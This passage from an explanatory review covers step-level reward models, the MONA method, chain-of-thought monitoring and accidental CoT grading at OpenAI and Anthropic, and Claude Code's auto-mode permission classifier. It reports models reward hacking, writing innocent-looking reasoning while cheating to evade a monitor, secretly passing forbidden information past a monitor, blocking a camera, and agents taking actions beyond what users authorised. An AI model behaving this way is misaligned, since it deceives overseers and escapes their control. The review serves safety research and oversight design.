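| 197,000 outcome labels, ImplicitPRM method | 41.5 |
| 3,200 outcome labels, TIPS | 77.7 |

Training made the model worse in three of the four cases, but the labels alone don't explain this. The untrained model and TIPS both reason in writing before they judge, while the other methods produce scores directly. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from TIPS, the gain from training fell from 13.9 points to 0.7. With a version of the model already trained to reason at length, TIPS scored 85.2, between GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and o1-mini (87.9).

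They also offer a theorem to explain why this works:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much the judge's written reasoning, Z, reveals about which steps are correct, Y, beyond what the judge could tell at first reading, R. The right side starts with H(D | R), the initial uncertainty about whether the solution is right, D. It then subtracts a term for how often the judge's final prediction is wrong, P_e, and a term for how uncertain the outcome would remain even if all the step labels were known.

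Suppose the initial uncertainty about the outcome is one bit, the judge's prediction is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits of uncertainty), and knowing the steps leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps still left 0.6 bits of uncertainty, the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. This could happen with an agent that made no clear mistake but never found the right file.

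Even in mathematics, the theorem only partly explains how the judge finds the faulty step. A yes-or-no outcome has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the bound cannot exceed one bit, but locating a fault that is equally likely to be in any of seven steps takes 2.8 bits. The judge could meet the bound by learning only that there is a fault, so its success at finding the right step must come partly from what it already knew about reasoning.

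The experiments support this interpretation. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with little training in long reasoning, its outcome predictions kept improving while its ability to find the faulty step peaked early and then declined. On records of agents' work, TIPS improved the rate of finding the first error by an average of only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and the rate remained below 50%.

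### Training the reasoner on step scores

A reward model that chooses well among ordinary solutions may fail once another model is trained to maximise its scores. Gadetsky and colleagues tested this with their own process reward model, trained without labels, and with a second one trained on PRM800K's human labels. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the first was correct 60.1% of the time and the second 60.0%. Eight other process reward models, trained on various kinds of labels, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes models trained on good labels from a model trained without any.

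The versions did give different results in reinforcement learning. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the scores from the human-labelled version as the only reward for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, training collapsed within 50 rounds. The model had learned to produce text that scored well without solving the problems. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers don't want. With a smaller mathematics model, the collapse took several hundred rounds.

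The unlabelled version lasted through training with both mathematics models. The smaller model then averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% after training on correct answers alone and 45.8% with the human-labelled version just before its collapse. But a third, general-purpose model learned to exploit the unlabelled version too. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why the unlabelled version was harder to exploit, so these results are not yet a reason to prefer reward models without human labels.

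In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared step rewards with outcome rewards, without using a reward model. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school word problems. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

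| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid solutions | Average difference in length from reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 |

Training on process rewards alone produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid solutions. The abstract says this training led to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's results show the reverse. The model earned credit for each matching calculation, but it rambled and contradicted itself. Giving the outcome a 10% weight seems to have prevented most of this.

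The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so the difference between 22% and 40% (10 solutions against 18) could be due to chance. The difference between 22% and 60% is too large to be explained that way. The untrained model's 33.1% accuracy is a low baseline because the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Even in mathematics, rewarding steps doesn't guarantee good reasoning. A model learns to produce what the reward measures, and a score for matching individual calculations doesn't measure whether they form an argument.

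### Rewarding approval instead of results

Some kinds of reward hacking take several steps, each of which looks acceptable alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for these even when the overseer can't detect them. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each action only for itself and never for what happens later. The overseer still considers the future, by basing approval on how useful the action seems likely to be later on.

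In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. Under MONA it maximises only

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval.

In one MONA experiment, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The first step earns a reward if the tests are correct, and the second if the program passes them. For example, if easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, and the program later earns 1 point on easy tests but only 0.6 on thorough ones, ordinary training favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.6. Under MONA, the later points don't count towards the first step. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 for usefulness and easy ones 0.2, training favours thorough tests by 1.8 points to 1.2.

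In the actual experiment, ordinary training did produce tests that were trivial to pass. MONA's model scored lower on the measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training also led to multi-step hacking in the other two experiments. In one, a model reviewing loan applications secretly passed the applicant's nationality to its later decision, despite a monitor. In the other, an agent in a simple grid game blocked a camera to score twice.

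The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. If the overseer waited to see whether the program passed, easy tests would earn approval again. Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes. This rules out Monte Carlo labels, even though they apply to individual steps. Uesato and colleagues' process reward model is closer to MONA, because people judged the steps as written and the training treated each step as a separate task.

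MONA's drawback is that the model can learn only strategies the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that played Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have withheld approval. In Go this would only make the program play worse, because winning is exactly what the designers want. But when the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may just exploit the reward, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

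MONA leaves other problems unsolved. An agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, and a single flattering answer can still win undeserved approval. A model may also pursue a hack that its training never rewarded.

Real overseers are also less reliable than the near-perfect ones in most of these experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the camera game with one that learned from examples.

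| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team had released, not from new training. In the third, the agent mostly failed to do anything useful, which would also keep it from cheating. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might raise the 11.9% and might also bring back the cheating.

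### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

In all the work discussed so far, the judge assesses whether a step is good. A monitor can also read a chain of thought for signs of what a model is about to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this works well, but that training on the monitor's verdicts can make the monitoring ineffective.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes the experiments in full. While OpenAI was training a reasoning model to write software, the model found two general ways to pass its tests without doing the work. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as the monitor, flagged 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions and final output. The reasoning model often stated its plan to cheat in plain words.

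The 95% covers two kinds of cheating that researchers could recognise afterwards with a simple text search. Nobody knows how many subtler cases the monitor missed, although the researchers noticed few.

In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues lowered a model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. At first, the model completed more tasks honestly and cheated no more than a model trained without the penalty. With further training, it learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. It cheated less often than the unpenalised model, but the monitor missed almost all of its cheating. The monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also read the code might have caught more.

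OpenAI recommends that developers not put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It advises great caution even with light pressure, because developers would find it hard to notice when a model starts to hide its intentions. If the raw reasoning is unfit for users to see, a second model can summarise it.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can apply this pressure without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought, ran it on past training and found several cases. The main public assessment of OpenAI's account is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood read a draft of the account, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions.

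The graders are language models that read a record of the model's work and give it a score that counts towards its reward. Because of a fault, some of them could also read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Nobody had told it to punish suspicious reasoning, but a grader that reads such reasoning might give a lower score anyway.

OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

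- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- It measured how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
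- It ran experiments that deliberately trained on the reasoning. These did not noticeably change the properties it measured, and all but one used more affected samples than any of the released models.

OpenAI concluded that substantial damage was unlikely. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

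The remaining concern is that these tests could miss effects that are too small or too specific. For example, if differently worded prompts make graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of scores. The reviewer estimates that a 1% effect could amount to 1.5 billion tokens of training pressure on the reasoning, assuming ten trillion tokens of training in total. That total is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't publish the figure.

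The review also describes a change that the monitoring score would miss. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, or about 15 in a million attempts overall (the review prints a figure ten times higher), and the grader marks down only those. The model might stop mentioning the desire but otherwise reason as before. A monitor would still catch most harmful actions, so the score would hardly change, but researchers would lose their evidence that something was wrong. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

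So the null result is good evidence against a large, general loss of readability, but weak evidence about rare statements, which matter most for safety monitoring. An experiment could test this directly by training a model that sometimes states a bad intention, showing its reasoning to an ordinary grader, and measuring how soon the statements disappear.

Anthropic had reported a similar error earlier in the year. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

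The 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% don't measure harm. Some reward code may have ignored the reasoning, but in other cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score how good a response is, and it could have affected their scores. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning and, unlike OpenAI, it reports no comparison of graders.

It does report some related tests. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its success on mathematics problems, so the model wasn't relying on hidden meanings in the wording to solve them. In a test where models try to complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate on records with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The grading error could have contributed to this rise, but so could the model's much greater capability, and Anthropic's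 data don't separate the two.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases, in Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. It argues that somebody could have found the 8% error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. The chance that all 100 would look normal is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so a check of 100 would have found it at most 1% of the time. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a record and checks whether the reward changes.

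The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI's audit later showed that it hadn't entirely done so. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has trained on its models' reasoning, and the company may not know either until it checks.

### Why the same method can help and harm

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, while Baker and colleagues warn against rewarding reasoning for looking clean. Both can be right because these rewards create different incentives.

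Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests on a programming task. It passes 40% of the time if it tries to solve the task honestly, and every time if it cheats. A monitor takes away 1 point whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat.

| What the model does | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
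| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

The penalty applies only to reasoning that reveals cheating, so honest work earns more reward than open cheating but less than silent cheating, which the reasoning doesn't mention. A model that rarely cheats silently at first will do more honest work until it learns to cheat silently. This matches the order of events in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

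When a judge rewards valid mathematics, it is grading the written steps themselves, so the easiest way to earn approval for the discount step in the shirt problem is usually to calculate the discount correctly. On hard problems, the model also needs its written steps to reach the answer, so leaving one out makes a wrong answer more likely. But it can carry out a simple cheat without writing it down. Redwood likewise thinks that training on the chain of thought mostly changes what a model tends to mention, not what it can do without writing it down. A cheat that takes long planning should therefore be harder to hide, though nobody has shown how much harder.

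Training on judgements of reasoning can go wrong in mathematics too. Palandye and colleagues' model earned rewards for its steps while writing muddled solutions, and Gadetsky and colleagues' models learned to exploit a reward model trained on human labels. But in mathematics a program can expose the problem by checking the final answer, whereas a model that has learned to hide its intentions may leave no such evidence.

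Developers can act on what a monitor finds without training on its verdicts. When OpenAI's monitor revealed the two ways of passing tests without doing the work, engineers fixed the faults that allowed them, so those cheats no longer worked. Anthropic similarly says that it doesn't train directly on its monitors and looks for the cause of a problem before it changes the training. Baker and colleagues warn that if engineers fix only the faults a monitor can find, training may still slowly reinforce the cheats it can't, although they had found no evidence of this.

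## Approval of an agent's steps in everyday use

Developers who use a coding agent may decide many times a day whether to allow its actions, such as deleting a folder or sending a file, but they usually don't assess the reasoning behind them. Anthropic has published detailed figures on these decisions from Claude Code, its coding agent.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve or refuse most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, makes most of these decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on its paid individual and team plans on 14 August. The newest version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of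 the product's documentation, also lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on other plans.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are stronger evidence of it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

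Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Outside researchers have found the same habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people who use AI agents; 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that learned a user's preferences from these clicks could therefore get them wrong.

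The prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

### How the classifier decides

Each action in auto mode goes through a fixed sequence:

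1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no approval, apart from a few protected locations.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. Its first stage writes a single token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons in writing about the same material and decides again.
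4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives a notice and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Once the person approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from March 2026 for both stages. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because the second stage checks only actions the first has blocked and can allow some of them, but it cannot catch any that the first missed.

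Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may still be wrong (about five in six, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous). A wrong block usually only makes the agent retry. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But we can't judge that without knowing how many of those blocks were correct.

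The notice to the agent originally included the reason for the block, but in most sessions it now contains only the words "Blocked by classifier". In the terms used for feedback on reasoning, this is a stop without a comment, and the agent has to work out what was wrong.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanation

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions, but not the agent's prose or tool results.

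Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the classifier because it could lead to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It also withholds tool results, which can contain text from strangers, including instructions meant to mislead a model. When Anthropic's engineers included both the prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping. When they removed the user's messages as well, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

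Without the agent's prose, the classifier can't detect a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, as a chain-of-thought monitor is meant to do. Without tool results, it also can't check the information an action is based on. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the jobs on a shared computer and cancels number abc123. The classifier receives the number but not the list of jobs, so it can't check whether the job belongs to the user or even whether the agent made the number up.

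In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had nine language models judge the same recorded actions under a common procedure. Even when the request stated exactly whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations if they couldn't see tool results, compared with 4% if they could.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps one at a time. If a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now first receives a report on whether any exists. It also blocks certain deletions by default when the target's name appeared only in an earlier tool result.

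### People and the classifier on the same commands

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The classifier then judged the same commands.

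The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refuses | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command needed approval from both a person and the classifier, the two together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A second judge helps only by catching what the first one misses, and people caught six of the classifier's 116 misses, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught.

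The overlap suggests that some commands were hard for both the testers and the classifier. Shared errors limit any pair of judges, but they explain little of this result. If the testers had caught 13.6% of the classifier's misses too, the total would have risen only to 90.5%. Adding people made so little difference mainly because they approved nearly everything.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than a change in each tester.

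### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without a person present. Anthropic also designed the study and built the classifier, and no outside group has repeated the experiment. Small design choices are unlikely to account for a 75-point gap, but its exact size may well depend on which commands Anthropic counted as dangerous.

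The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers would be with their own work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful.

The dangerous command was also a substitute that the agent had not produced itself while doing its task. The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, so it probably catches an unrelated command more easily. Agents more often cause trouble by taking a reasonable step too far. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. A tester who refused 14% of all prompts at random would have scored as well as the average participant.

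Anthropic's set of real cases is a harder test, though a small one. The classifier missed about nine (17%) of the 52 actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also moved the classifier to a newer model since then. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

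Some of those 52 cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action, so people sometimes catch actions that the classifier would miss. The set can't show how often they do. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain riskier work, and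 more harm, even if manual review is the better safeguard. The comparison also relies on a language model to grade the harm, and on a flagging system that may select different kinds of session in the two modes.

### What careful review can do

The 13.6% figure comes from people clicking through prompts while trying to get something else done. Two independent studies indicate roughly how much better people do when the decisions are their main task.

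Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information.

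| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

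The last group approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as the first. Most of the improvement came from adding the exact details, the restriction and the log of earlier steps. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A developer who meets one dangerous command in a thousand doesn't have that reason. Spending 33 seconds on each of 100 prompts would also take the developer almost an hour. The study shows what people can do with good information, but it doesn't show whether they would keep doing it for a whole working day.

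Real prompts often leave out this kind of information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it removes a folder of temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so even a person who reads every word can't tell which files will be deleted.

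In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a language model screened the actions first and sent only the doubtful ones to the person, which reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10. It sent all seven of the actions that went beyond the task, but people approved 46% of them, so the smaller number of prompts didn't make people stricter.

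These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan's prompts were few and described each action in plain language. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes. In the screened group, 84% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. A third group set rules in advance and blocked even less, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved most of the agent's requests.

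### Plans and single actions

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and asks the user to approve a plan of changes before it edits anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

A user who rejects a plan selects "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for something different rather than objections to something dangerous. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often users detect errors. But it does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them, which they seldom seem to do with single commands.

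The difference is probably due in part to how much information the reviewer gets. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the reviewer the most information. Most real prompts show only a raw one-line command, which gives the least. Reviewers also see one plan per task instead of dozens of prompts, and a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier.

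Actions taken under an approved plan can still be unsafe, just as the shirt problem had errors despite a correct plan. When auto mode is available, Claude Code's first option for accepting a plan also switches the session to auto mode. The person then reviews the plan and the classifier checks the actions, so each handles the kind of decision it seems better at. Nobody has yet tested this combination against either form of review alone.

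### Limits that the user never stated

A plan to "delete old experiment files" may leave out whose files the agent will delete. Classifiers do badly when the user's request leaves this out too. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks of this sort soon after its launch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, partly because its classifier never checks edits to files in the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the limits and wrongly flagged 31.9% of those that stayed within them.

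Ji and colleagues say that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks are so different. Most real requests are presumably less ambiguous than those in the study, but the results show where the classifier is weakest.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks to test Claude Code and two competitors with similar systems, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added one sentence to each request and had each classifier judge the same recorded actions again. For example, one added sentence limited deletions to files that belong to a user called alex and to one project.

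| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The table doesn't rank the products fairly, because each classifier judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 forbidden actions and Codex's proposed 84. The results also vary by chance with so few actions. Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs with the same requests.

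Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results. A classifier can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given, and neither a stronger model nor more information about the files reliably helped while the rule was missing. The stronger model appeared to help only in Claude Code, where misses fell from ten to one, but there it had refused to answer at the second stage, which the system treats as a block. In another test, it also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

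Unlike a classifier, the person who made the request knows the rule, as the traveller who hates early flights does. But a user can apply it at a permission prompt only if the prompt shows details such as whose files the agent is about to delete. Stating the rule at the start may be more effective. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with an added sentence stating the rule, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. However, these sentences came from the answer key and were complete. A real user would forget some limits and discover others only when the agent crossed them.

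Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that the classifier will enforce it. Codex's classifier rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation for every decision, so the limit is lost if the system shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write the limit into their settings as a rule, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
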